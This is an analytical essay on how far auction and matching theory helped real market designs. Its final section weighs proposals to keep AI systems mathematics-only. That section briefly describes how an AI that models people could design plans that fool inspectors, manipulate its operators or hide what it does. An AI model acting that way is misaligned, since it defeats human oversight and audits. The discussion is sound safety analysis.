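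A design can also fail politically before anyone uses it. In *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2007) describes an online market the Pentagon planned, in which people would have bet on terrorist attacks. Similar markets had predicted American elections better than the latest polls. In 2003 two senators denounced the plan, and the government quickly withdrew it.

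Thirteen cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The cases also do not establish what the theory itself contributed when the conditions were right.

### The theorists' case

Many auction theorists give the theory most of the credit. Teytelboym and colleagues call auction design "one of the great success stories in economics", though they add that it grew out of a continuous exchange between theory and practice. They connect the FCC's format to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who imagined an auctioneer adjusting the price of each good until supply equals demand. Walras's traders answer the auctioneer honestly, but real companies may understate their demand to keep prices low. In this account, Milgrom and Wilson took the rising prices from Walras and added features, such as the activity rule, to deal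 with strategic bidders.

The best evidence for the theory is a correct prediction made in advance. The Dutch auction and Yahoo's experiment each supply one. In Yahoo's experiment, reserve prices raised revenue most on keywords with few advertisers, as the theory predicted. The FCC's first auctions are weaker evidence because theorists had good arguments on both sides of the main design choices.

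McAfee and McMillan helped to spread the story of a triumph for game theory, but they ended the same article with the more modest claim that the real value of theory lies in "developing intuition". The models that helped them most isolated a single effect. Elaborate models meant to capture more of reality helped less, because their results depended on the particular equations chosen.

Alexandrova and Northcott report that McMillan's earlier article explaining the FCC's choices grew out of a document he wrote for the FCC while theorists working for different phone companies were giving conflicting advice. The FCC needed to show that it had considered all of this advice, so Alexandrova and Northcott suggest that the article may have been partly public relations.

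### Design as engineering

Roth argues that theory, experiments and computation complement one another in designing markets, as they do in building bridges. In the simplest physical model of a suspension bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. Engineers need that model, but they also have to know about metals, soil, wind and water. They often can't solve the resulting problems with equations, so they test models of the bridge or simulate it on a computer.

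When he began to redesign the medical match in 1995, only the counterexamples in his book on matching applied directly. The theorems all assumed a market without couples or linked jobs. A theorem about a simple market may not hold in a complicated one, but an example in which couples make stability impossible is a valid warning about any market with couples.

The counterexamples did not show how often such problems would occur. Roth says the theory lacked "a sense of magnitudes". Simulations on real rankings provided it, and they found a stable matching every time. Theorems that explained part of this success came years later, but Roth had about a year to deliver a design, as did the designers of the FCC's auctions.

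An experiment also helped explain why Cambridge and the London Hospital had kept unstable clearinghouses for years. Both used a method called linear programming. To test whether it had some advantage that the theory of stability overlooked, Utku Ünver compared it in the laboratory with the kind of algorithm that had failed in Newcastle. Linear programming did no better when the markets were otherwise identical, so the two clearinghouses probably survived because their markets were unusually small.

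Roth's view describes the medical match well, but it would be hard to prove wrong. Almost any successful design uses some theory, testing and calculation, and Roth does not say how much each contributes, which a designer with little money would need to know.

### Models as open formulas

Alexandrova and Northcott give a more precise account. They ask how a model with many false assumptions can help people build an auction that works, and they find the usual answers inadequate for the FCC case.

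Two accounts of when a model applies fit the 1994 case poorly. The first is that a model applies when its important assumptions are true, or when somebody can replace the false ones with truer ones and still get the result. Nobody could do that in 1994, when the models assumed perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets and nearly all of them covered the sale of a single item. The second is that models identify stable tendencies, such as the tendency of negative charges to repel each other even when other forces are at work. But Plott's group found that the effect of one auction rule often depended on the other rules and on the software.

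Alexandrova and Northcott therefore treat a model as an open formula: "in situation x, feature F causes behaviour B". The model suggests F and B but leaves x blank. The formula makes no claim about the world until somebody fills in x, and the conditions that go there need not be the model's own assumptions. Using it takes three stages, which a rule about when an auction closes can illustrate:

1. Choose the feature and the behaviour. Here F is a rule that keeps the auction open until bidding stops, and B is that people bid seriously before the last moment.
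2. Fill in the conditions. On a website selling one item at a time, the rule might require ten minutes without a bid. In the FCC's auction, the rule applied to all the licences together, and the conditions also had to include the activity rule, which stopped companies from holding back.
3. Confirm the claim by finding or building a real situation in which F does cause B.

Roth and Axel Ockenfels found some evidence for the third stage in website auctions. Auctions on eBay ended at a fixed time, while those on Amazon continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bids were concentrated near the end on eBay but not on Amazon. But the two sites also differed in other ways. Roth and Ockenfels then worked with Dan Ariely to run both kinds of auction in a laboratory, selling the same goods to randomly assigned bidders, and got the same result. Plott's group tested the closing rule of the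 FCC's auction together with everything else.

If a model's assumptions are true of a market, the model's results hold there too. An open formula lets designers choose the conditions but carries no such guarantee, so they have to confirm it again in each new setting. For example, the rule that kept licences open worked in America and Britain, but in the Netherlands it gave weak newcomers little reason to enter.

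Alexandrova and Northcott argue that the success of the FCC's auction is evidence for its particular set of rules and software, not for auction theory. New Zealand had much the same theory available and failed. They compare auction designers to Formula One engineers, who all know roughly the same physics, but the teams with the most money for testing and development usually win. In their view, new economic theory has scientific value only if it helps the designers.

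This conclusion fits the FCC's auction better than some later cases. Choi and Mela replaced a false assumption about advertisers with a truer one and got better reserve prices, which nobody could have done in 1994. Yahoo's experiment tested a specific prediction of the theory, about keywords with few advertisers, so it supports more than one set of rules. In both cases, the researchers had plenty of data and could run controlled experiments on real bidders. Designers can rely more directly on a model when they can check its assumptions. Otherwise, they have to treat it as an open formula.

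New Zealand's failure is also weaker evidence against theory than it seems, because the government did not use a relevant part of that theory, Myerson's work on reserve prices.

### Making bidders fit the theory

Guala, whose 2007 essay describes the Pentagon's plan, explains the successes differently. Economic theory assumes that people pursue their own gain intelligently. Guala considers this kind of rationality fragile, and thinks market designers succeed by creating the conditions in which people behave this way.

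He divides experimental economists into testers and builders. Many people cooperate in laboratory games where they would earn more by being selfish. Testers treat this as evidence against the theory, while builders ask which payments and rules would make people behave as the theory predicts.

A laboratory market shows how builders work. In one of Guala's examples, each person can trade one unit, and the experimenter sets what a unit costs each seller and what it is worth to each buyer:

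| Sellers or buyers | Cost or value |
|---|---|
| 20 sellers | 10 tokens |
| 10 sellers | 30 tokens |
| 10 buyers | 35 tokens |
| 20 buyers | 15 tokens |

The experimenter later exchanges the tokens for money, so everyone has a reason to want more of them. At a price of 15 tokens, the 20 cheaper sellers supply all the buyers who value a unit at 35 and half of those who value it at 15. This produces the greatest possible gain of 10 × 25 + 10 × 5 = 300 tokens. If a seller with a cost of 30 replaces one with a cost of 10, the total falls by 20, so the experimenter can measure exactly how well the rules work, which isn't possible in real markets.

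Auction designers have other ways to make bidders behave more as the theory assumes. The activity rule makes them bid early, and hiding information makes signalling harder. Many bidders also hire game theorists. Ken Binmore, who helped design the British 3G auction, said that every bidder had a "pet game theorist". That makes it safer for each company to assume that its rivals are behaving sensibly.

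Small details can upset such arrangements. Cramton advised a bidder in the FCC's first auction, where companies that already held the high bid sometimes pretended to place another to hide that fact. At first only companies that had really bid could get a written confirmation, so the pretence was easy to see through. From round 18, the FCC gave a confirmation to anyone who asked, but staff folded the paper differently for real and pretended bids.

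Guala explains well why testing mattered so much, but designers do not always need participants to fit the theory. Almost a quarter of the medical students in one study misreported their preferences even though honesty was their best strategy, and the Match still works. Designers can also adapt the theory to the participants, as Choi and Mela did for advertisers.

### Whose interests shaped the FCC's rules?

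Edward Nik-Khah, a historian of economics, denies that game theory dictated the FCC's auction design. He points out that theorists could not agree on which rules would be most efficient. He argues that phone companies used this disagreement to present self-serving proposals as aimed at efficiency. He also considers revenue the auctions' only success, since they did not achieve other goals, such as wider ownership and rural access to wireless technology.

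Guala (2006), in *Getting the FCC auctions straight*, replied that theory and experiments did help show that selling licences individually was better than accepting bids on packages, the main alternative. Cramton mostly disagrees with Nik-Khah about the other goals. Alexandrova and Northcott say only that the auctions worked better than hearings, lotteries and the designs that other countries had used.

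Companies' interests clearly influenced which economists took part and what they proposed. But the companies disagreed about what they wanted from the design, and though they all would have liked low prices, they paid more than the industry had expected. Pacific Bell would not pay for the software that showed its own advisers' design could work. Nik-Khah's argument is most convincing on questions that theory left open, such as package bidding, where an adviser could support a client's preference without saying anything false. It does not explain why the auctions ran smoothly once the FCC had chosen the rules.

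### Does game theory have any practical use?

Ariel Rubinstein, a prominent game theorist, has long doubted that game theory is useful in practice. He compares its models to fables, which people may use to sharpen their thinking but not to decide what to do. He suspects that when game theorists give good advice, it comes from their intelligence and experience, not from the theory.

Several cases support him. Medical administrators found a stable algorithm by trial and error a decade before Gale and Shapley published theirs. Google's engineers built the generalized second-price auction before anyone had analysed it. Most of SpectrumCo's savings probably came from a forecast based on companies' budgets, and that forecast relied more on past bids than on game theory. Guala also cites tests by Rubinstein suggesting that students play games much the same way before and after a game theory course.

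Yahoo's reserve prices are the clearest evidence against Rubinstein, because theory improved on a decade of trial and error. No manager could have judged several hundred thousand keywords one by one. Rubinstein could reply that a clever manager might have done as well by raising every price equally, which Yahoo did not test.

Theory also helps people avoid mistakes. Trial and error led Newcastle, Birmingham and Sheffield to clearinghouses that collapsed, and anyone who understood stability could have seen the danger. The Dutch government needed only to know that weak bidders stay away from auctions they expect to lose. Rubinstein is probably right that advanced theorems rarely give useful advice on their own, but the cases do not support the broader claim that game theory has no practical use.

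### The cases people remember

Successful designs attract articles and prizes, and people forget most of the others. Guala (2001), in *Building economic machines*, called the FCC auctions one of the few cases of economic engineering that had won wide praise and imitation. If 40 governments adopted a new auction format that made no difference, and a quarter of them did well for other reasons, a collection of success stories would contain ten cases that appeared to show the format worked.

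Evidence that includes the failures is therefore worth more. Two examples are the nine European 3G auctions and Roth's list of clearinghouses, which covers dentists, pharmacists, osteopaths, Canadian lawyers and American sororities as well as the British regions. All nine stable clearinghouses on the list were still in use in 2002, but only two of the seven unstable ones were. If stability made no difference, the chance that all five failures would be among the unstable entries would be about 1 in 200. The lawyers' clearinghouse in British Columbia was stable but closed. Counting it as a separate failure raises the chance of a pattern at least this strong to 1 in 57.

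These odds overstate the evidence somewhat, because some markets copied others and Roth's list covers only markets that he and his colleagues had studied. But two of the markets allow a more direct comparison, because Edinburgh's doctors and America's osteopaths each abandoned an unstable clearinghouse and then kept a stable one.

Economists also tended to choose markets that already had clear rules and an organisation willing to change them. Their record in those markets is weak evidence of how useful the theory would be in a market without either.

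### Who measured the gains

Most of the estimates come from people who helped produce the gains. Milgrom and his fellow advisers calculated SpectrumCo's saving, Roth evaluated his own algorithm, and one of the two people who wrote Yahoo's study worked for Yahoo. Klemperer compared the British 3G auction, which he had helped design, with its rivals. Milgrom and Segal used simulations to assess the kind of format they had helped design for the incentive auction. Surveys of the field are not fully independent either. Teytelboym and colleagues thank Milgrom and Wilson for being "extraordinary teachers and mentors".

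Many of these people have also been in business together. Guala notes that the principals of Market Design Inc., a consulting company founded in 1995, included Milgrom, Wilson, McAfee, McMillan, Cramton, Bulow, Maskin and Lawrence Ausubel.

Such ties caused a public dispute over the incentive auction. ProMarket's *Was the 2017 FCC Spectrum Auction a Success or a Disappointing Failure* (2020) reports that the economist Glen Weyl blamed the auction's design for its results and pointed to links between its designers and economists who had helped private equity firms profit from it. Cramton had advised one such firm, MSD Capital, and Ausubel's company had worked for the FCC. ProMarket found clear academic and business connections between Cramton and Ausubel, but apparently none between Cramton and Milgrom, although both had earlier been involved in Market Design Inc. Cramton answered that regulators'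 rules forbid communication about auction strategy. The connections do not show that anyone broke those rules, but they mean the people best qualified to judge an auction often know its designers well.

Outsiders can check some of the results. The FCC publishes its bids, so anyone can recalculate SpectrumCo's saving. Yahoo's random control group limited how much its researchers' hopes could affect the result, although the data belonged to the company. It is much harder to check what would have happened without the theorists, because the answer usually depends on a comparison the theorists constructed themselves.

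Google's case has the opposite problem, because its opponents in court wanted the gains to look large and improper. A company that uses theory to profit at others' expense also has good reason to keep it secret, as Google did with Project Bernanke. The published record may therefore omit some large gains as well as many failures.

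## What the cases imply for AI restricted to mathematics

Some people used auction mathematics to gain a great deal at others' expense, so these cases are a useful test of proposals to make AI safer by restricting it to mathematics and science.

### Proposals to keep knowledge of people out of AI

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). A human model, as they use the term, is anything in an AI system that represents what people want or how they think and behave. They worry most about audits. For example, an AI might design a transit system for a city, and inspectors would examine the plans before anyone builds it. If the AI has learned what people approve of, its plans may impress the inspectors but work badly.

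An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken an audit. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what inspectors like, and they start approving 60 per cent of its bad designs, only 60 per cent of the approved designs are good.

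Knowledge of people also makes it easier for an AI to manipulate its operators or hide what it is doing, because it can predict what they will overlook. This knowledge makes bugs more dangerous too. An AI that accidentally pursues the opposite of its goal will probably do less harm if the goal concerns puzzles than if it concerns what people want. Garrabrant later put more weight on inspecting an AI's inner workings. He expects it to be easier to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

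In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and check its inner workings for signs that it was modelling anything else. Hubinger thought the technology it produced could bring huge economic benefits, and perhaps a decisive strategic advantage. But STEM AI could not help researchers align other AI systems with human values, because its safety depends on it not modelling people.

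Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes a similar idea, an AI that could help with safety research but does not understand human psychology. The post predicts that AI without such limits will eventually be more powerful.

Other proposals restrict AI in other ways. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes Microsoft's plan for very capable systems that each specialise in one field, such as medicine, and argues that these will be easier to control. But he also wants everyone to have an AI companion, which would need detailed information about its user. Yoshua Bengio, according to Fortune (2026), wants to remove an AI's goals and leave it able only to make honest predictions, which could include predictions about people. *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes confining an AI's effects to a limited area where operators can interrupt it.

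Kumar and Garrabrant had their own doubts. People can rarely specify exactly what they want, so an AI that knows nothing about them may misunderstand its task. AI with human models may also perform better. Even abstract tasks leak information about people, since a puzzle reveals something about its designer. The two also asked how anyone would use a superhuman theorem prover to make the future better.

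### An argument that mathematics alone is harmless

Kumar and Garrabrant are mainly concerned with what an AI might do to its own operators. Auctions tell us more about another danger, that people will use an AI's results to gain an advantage over other people. There is a tempting argument that a mathematics-only system avoids this danger as well:

1. Strategic theory gives an advantage only to someone who knows the facts of a particular game, such as who is playing and what they can afford.
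2. A system that knows only mathematics does not have those facts.
3. Nobody else combines the system's theory with the facts.

If all three premises are true, the system's strategic theory has no effect, however advanced it is. The third premise is easy to overlook because it is about the system's users.

### Does an advantage always require facts?

For bidders, the first premise is mostly true. SpectrumCo needed a forecast of its rivals' spending, and oil companies with a neighbouring tract profited from geological data. Facts can also change what a theorem implies. Milgrom told the Technology Policy Institute that the American phone industry was very fragmented at the time of the first spectrum auctions. In Europe, established companies could guess which licences they would end up with, and preferred not to pay for them.

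The combinatorial clock auction, which many governments have used to sell spectrum, is another example. Its supporters claimed that it left much less room for strategic bidding, but Janssen and Karamychev (2013) found that it gives bidders significant opportunities for gaming once you account for the fact that phone companies have limited budgets and care how much their rivals pay. Unlike a company that cares only about its own licences, one that wants its rivals to be short of money has a reason to increase their bills.

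Designers often need fewer facts, because a mechanism collects them from the participants. Deferred acceptance works for any set of rankings in the simple model, so its inventors did not need to know what any doctor wanted. In the incentive auction, the falling offers revealed which station owners would sell cheaply. Designers need more facts when they want to take a larger share of the gain, as Yahoo did with its reserve prices.

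A bidder can sometimes gain an advantage by knowing little more than the auction's rules. Under the VCG rule, two companies that each want one licence can win both licences for nothing by agreeing to bid far more than the licences are worth to them. They do not need to know what a rival will offer for the pair. If each bids $10 billion, they pay nothing as long as the rival offers no more than $10 billion for the pair and nobody else bids for a single licence. A system that knew only the VCG formula could discover this strategy.

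### Can a system know only mathematics?

Developers can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a system. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did poorly on tests of the subject but matched models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

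The filtered models could still use facts that somebody gave them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when each question came with the relevant abstract. A mathematics-only system might likewise lack information about advertisers but still be able to use a description supplied by a user.

Knowledge of people would also be harder to filter out than knowledge of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Facts about how people think and choose appear in novels, news reports, emails and price lists. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of its target documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Newer methods remove individual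 tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that token-level methods become more effective as models grow, and still work when some of the labels are wrong.

Developers could instead train an AI only on mathematics, although the systems that proved theorems about auctions in 2026 were general language models trained on human writing. The problems given to such an AI would still reveal information about the world. A theorem about bidders with budgets reveals that some bidders have budgets. The FCC's list of television stations that could not share a channel roughly shows where Americans live, because stations cluster around cities.

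Withholding knowledge of people from an AI also doesn't withhold knowledge of software, which now places many bids. A system that is good at mathematics could analyse a bidding program as it would any other algorithm. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that language models may follow formal instructions more consistently than people do, but that their behaviour can depend on the wording of their prompts. As AI agents make more of the decisions in a market, gaining an advantage there will depend less on understanding people and more on understanding AI.

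### What a mathematics-only system could have contributed

Suppose each group in these cases had been able to consult a system that was brilliant at mathematics but knew nothing about people or markets:

| Case | What it could have supplied | What it could not have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| American spectrum, 1994 | The theorem about substitutes and the warning about exposure | How much more licences were worth together, and how people bid in Plott's laboratory |
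| SpectrumCo, 2006 | When to quit bidding for a pair of licences | Rivals' budgets, and how slowly Wireless DBS made decisions |
| European 3G, 2000–01 | A proof that weak bidders may gain nothing by entering | The number of established companies, and which newcomers would become their partners |
| Medical match, 1998 | Deferred acceptance, and examples with linked jobs but no stable matching | The number of couples, and how few hospitals each doctor ranked |
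| Kidney exchange | Trading cycles, and the gain from cycles of three | Surgeons' limits, patients' antibodies and hospitals' reasons for holding back pairs |
| Yahoo, 2008 | The reserve price formula and the equilibrium of its auction | What advertisers would pay for a click |
| Incentive auction, 2016–17 | The descending clock and a much faster check for free channels | Which stations interfered with one another |
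| Google's Project Bernanke | The profit from withholding a second bid | Rivals' past bids, and control of an exchange that publishers needed |

The table assumes that somebody asked the system the right question, which favors the system. Gale and Shapley had to think of stability before they could prove anything about it. A system asked to fill as many jobs as possible might have given a correct answer that doctors and hospitals would have abandoned, as they abandoned the matching scheme in Newcastle.

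Mathematics alone was not enough for the medical match. An AI restricted to mathematics could have proved that linked jobs may make a stable matching impossible, but not that this would rarely happen in practice, which Roth and Peranson learned from real rankings.

Kidney exchange might have gone worse with an AI restricted to mathematics. The AI could have found the best cycles of any length, including ones far too long for surgeons to carry out. If it had assumed the wrong mix of patients, as economists did at first, it would also have undervalued long chains. Some patients would then have missed out on a transplant even though the AI's proofs were correct.

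An AI restricted to mathematics would have been most useful in the incentive auction. Once the FCC had listed which stations interfered with one another, checking whether a group of them could fit into the available channels was a purely mathematical problem, and the auction depended on solving it quickly. Restricted AI could therefore be valuable, especially to an institution that already knows its own market.

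### How theory and facts come together

The third premise, that nobody combines the theory with the facts, is false in all of these cases. Each time, the people who knew the market brought in the theory or people who understood it. People with such knowledge of a market could do the same with a mathematics-only system in at least four ways.

The simplest way to get a strategic advantage from an AI restricted to mathematics is for users to supply the facts and act on the answer. SpectrumCo's advisers could have removed every mention of phones and money from their problem, and the system could not have distinguished a billion-dollar auction from homework. They could have asked only at what point a player who wants a pair of items should quit, given how high each rival might go, as in the two-licence example that Bulow and colleagues worked out.

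Published rules can also give the system much of what it needs. The FCC's 1994 rules described exactly which bids were allowed and what happened after each one. A system could have worked out from the rules alone that bidders could exchange messages cheaply, since changing the last three digits of a $16 million bid costs at most $999, less than 0.01% of the bid. But some things that matter are outside the rules. No analysis of the Dutch auction's bidding rules would have predicted Telfort's letter threatening to sue Versatel, because the letter was not a move in the auction.

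A third way is to give the system records of past bids, which can serve as a human model even without names or descriptions. Yahoo summarised the advertisers on each keyword with just three averages. A system given only the numbers from earlier spectrum auctions could have found the pattern SpectrumCo used, in which the total of all bids levels off close to the final revenue.

The system would not have identified budgets as the cause of this pattern or predicted when an exception would occur. Its forecast would have been far too high in early 2008, because it could not have accounted for the possibility that Google might bid without wanting to win. Bid records can therefore replace a good deal of knowledge about people, except when a bidder has an unusual motive.

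Finally, a general AI system can translate between the market and the mathematics. Deng, Wang and Savani (2025), in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations*, used language models to turn plain-English descriptions of games into formal game trees, whose equilibria existing software can calculate. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) works in the other direction. In games with hidden information, rules derived from a solver helped a language model infer equilibrium strategies for situations it had not seen. The paper suggests auctions and bargaining as possible extensions.

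Some evidence also suggests that practice on written problems carries over to actual play. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a small language model on up to 1,800 economics problems, then had it play ten simple games against itself. It reached an equilibrium in 69 per cent of trials, up from 59 per cent before training. Against another model, its win rate rose from 49 to 56 per cent, with only ten trials per game.

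This is weak evidence about restricted AI, because the model had already learned from general text and some of the problems were about psychological biases. A model can also reach an equilibrium without gaining an advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, the trained model reached the equilibrium every time, even though both players would have done better if both had cooperated.

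AI agents do not yet trade well in every market. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic laboratory experiments in which buyers and sellers both make offers, as in many financial markets, but used language models in place of people. The models' prices approached equilibrium more slowly than people's did, or not at all, and the models realised less of the possible gain from trade. These experiments tested models trading for themselves, so they do not show that models would be poor at describing a market to a mathematical system or explaining its answer to a person.

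### Limits of the comparison

Success in auctions is weak evidence that the same theory would help anyone take over a government, so these cases could make strategic mathematics look more dangerous than it is. SpectrumCo's saving depended on the FCC, which made every bidder follow the rules and then recognised the winners' licences. The medical match works because hospitals and doctors agree to accept its results. Someone trying to seize power by force or fraud would have no such institution to rely on, and their opponents would not be limited to a list of permitted bids. Institutions can also change their rules in response, as the FCC did when it restricted jump bids less than two years after SpectrumCo used them.

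The cases also provide little evidence about an AI that manipulates its own operators, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. The nearest example is Pacific Telephone hiring a theorist to warn its rivals about the winner's curse before the Los Angeles auction. A system with no model of humans could have proved the theorem behind the warning, but it would not have known which bidders to frighten with it. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's view that human models make manipulation easier, but it also shows that people can use a restricted system's correct results to manipulate one another.

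In other ways, the cases could make strategic mathematics look safer than it is. Auctions are a poor guide to mathematics that works directly on machines, such as codebreaking, where an attacker may need to know very little about people.

Economists who could translate between the theory and real auctions were also scarce, and the FCC and the phone companies relied on a small group of them. Capable AI could give similar help to thousands of companies at once, including those in markets too small to justify paying a famous economist.

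If every bidder gets the same help, their advantages over one another may largely cancel out. Binmore remarked that every bidder in the British 3G auction had a game theorist, which is close to this situation. But other people could still lose. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose most where both local competitors had it, and drivers paid more.

Cheap translation would change only one of the six conditions that seemed to matter in these cases. A company would still need good data, a way to test its plans and, if it wanted to change the rules, the authority to do so. Organisations that already have all of these may therefore benefit most. Google had plenty of experts, so cheaper expertise would have made little difference to it. It would matter more to an ad exchange or online marketplace that has the data but has never hired an auction theorist.

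### Comparing safeguards

If the danger comes from combining theory with facts, a safeguard can act on the theory, the facts, the person asking or the answer:

| Safeguard | What it might have prevented | What it might have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding theory | Yahoo's reserve prices and some of SpectrumCo's saving | Kidney exchange, the redesigned match and the incentive auction |
| Withholding behavioural data | Most of SpectrumCo's saving, Yahoo's gain and Project Bernanke | The tests that showed the new match was safe, and the discovery that long kidney chains help |
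| Limiting who may pose problems | SpectrumCo's saving, if only public bodies could ask | The FCC's 1994 format, which bidders' advisers proposed |
| Reviewing outputs | Very little | Delays, which matter most during an auction |

Withholding theory looks like the worst of the four options. Most of the theory had been in journals for years. If Klemperer (2002) is right that advanced results matter little for designing auctions, a ban on them would have changed little. A wider ban would not have stopped pricing programs that learn by trial and error, or Google's engineers, who built their first search auction before anyone had analysed it. It would have hurt governments and hospitals, which gained from avoiding mistakes that theory could explain. A capable mathematical system could also rediscover whatever its developers left out.

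Withholding behavioural data would have prevented much more. Yahoo could not have calculated its reserve prices without records of bids, and Google could not have known where to spend the money it saved by lowering publishers' prices. The FCC has tried a mild version of this by hiding bidders' names during an auction, but bidders can still forecast the total.

How much useful work a ban on data would block depends on whose data it covers. A ban covering doctors' rankings would have prevented Roth and Peranson from checking how many applicants their algorithm affected. A ban limited to competitors' bids would not have affected the medical match or kidney exchange. But that ban would have had to apply to the company holding the data, because Google did not need an AI developer's permission to use its own records.

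Limiting who may pose problems would require someone to judge the users. If only public bodies could consult the system, the FCC could have used it but SpectrumCo could not. But Pacific Bell's and AirTouch's advisers proposed the format the FCC adopted, so this rule might have deprived the public of a better auction. A rule that admitted established companies would have let in Google. Official status does not guarantee good results either, since New Zealand's government had the authority to design its own auction and still sold a nationwide licence for $5,000.

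Reviewing outputs works well for checking whether mathematics is correct. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a system that does not know what reviewers like is less able to fool them. But reviewers cannot tell from a correct proof what it will be used for. Myerson's formula looks the same whether a government uses it to avoid selling a licence too cheaply or an advertising exchange uses it to charge each buyer more. Review can also be too slow. The medical match could have waited weeks for it, but SpectrumCo had to decide what to bid several times a day.

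Reviewers learn more if they can see how someone uses the mathematics. For example, the judge in Google's search case required the company to disclose material changes to its ad auctions. If such an order had been in force earlier, advertisers might have noticed squashing and randomised ranking, whether a person or an AI had worked out the formulas.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining two of the safeguards by training a model without certain dangerous knowledge, then letting only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. An AI company could likewise train a model without bid records and give a regulator, but not a bidder, access to them. This works only if the AI company controls the data. But SpectrumCo's advisers used bids that the FCC had published, and Google had collected its own bid data.
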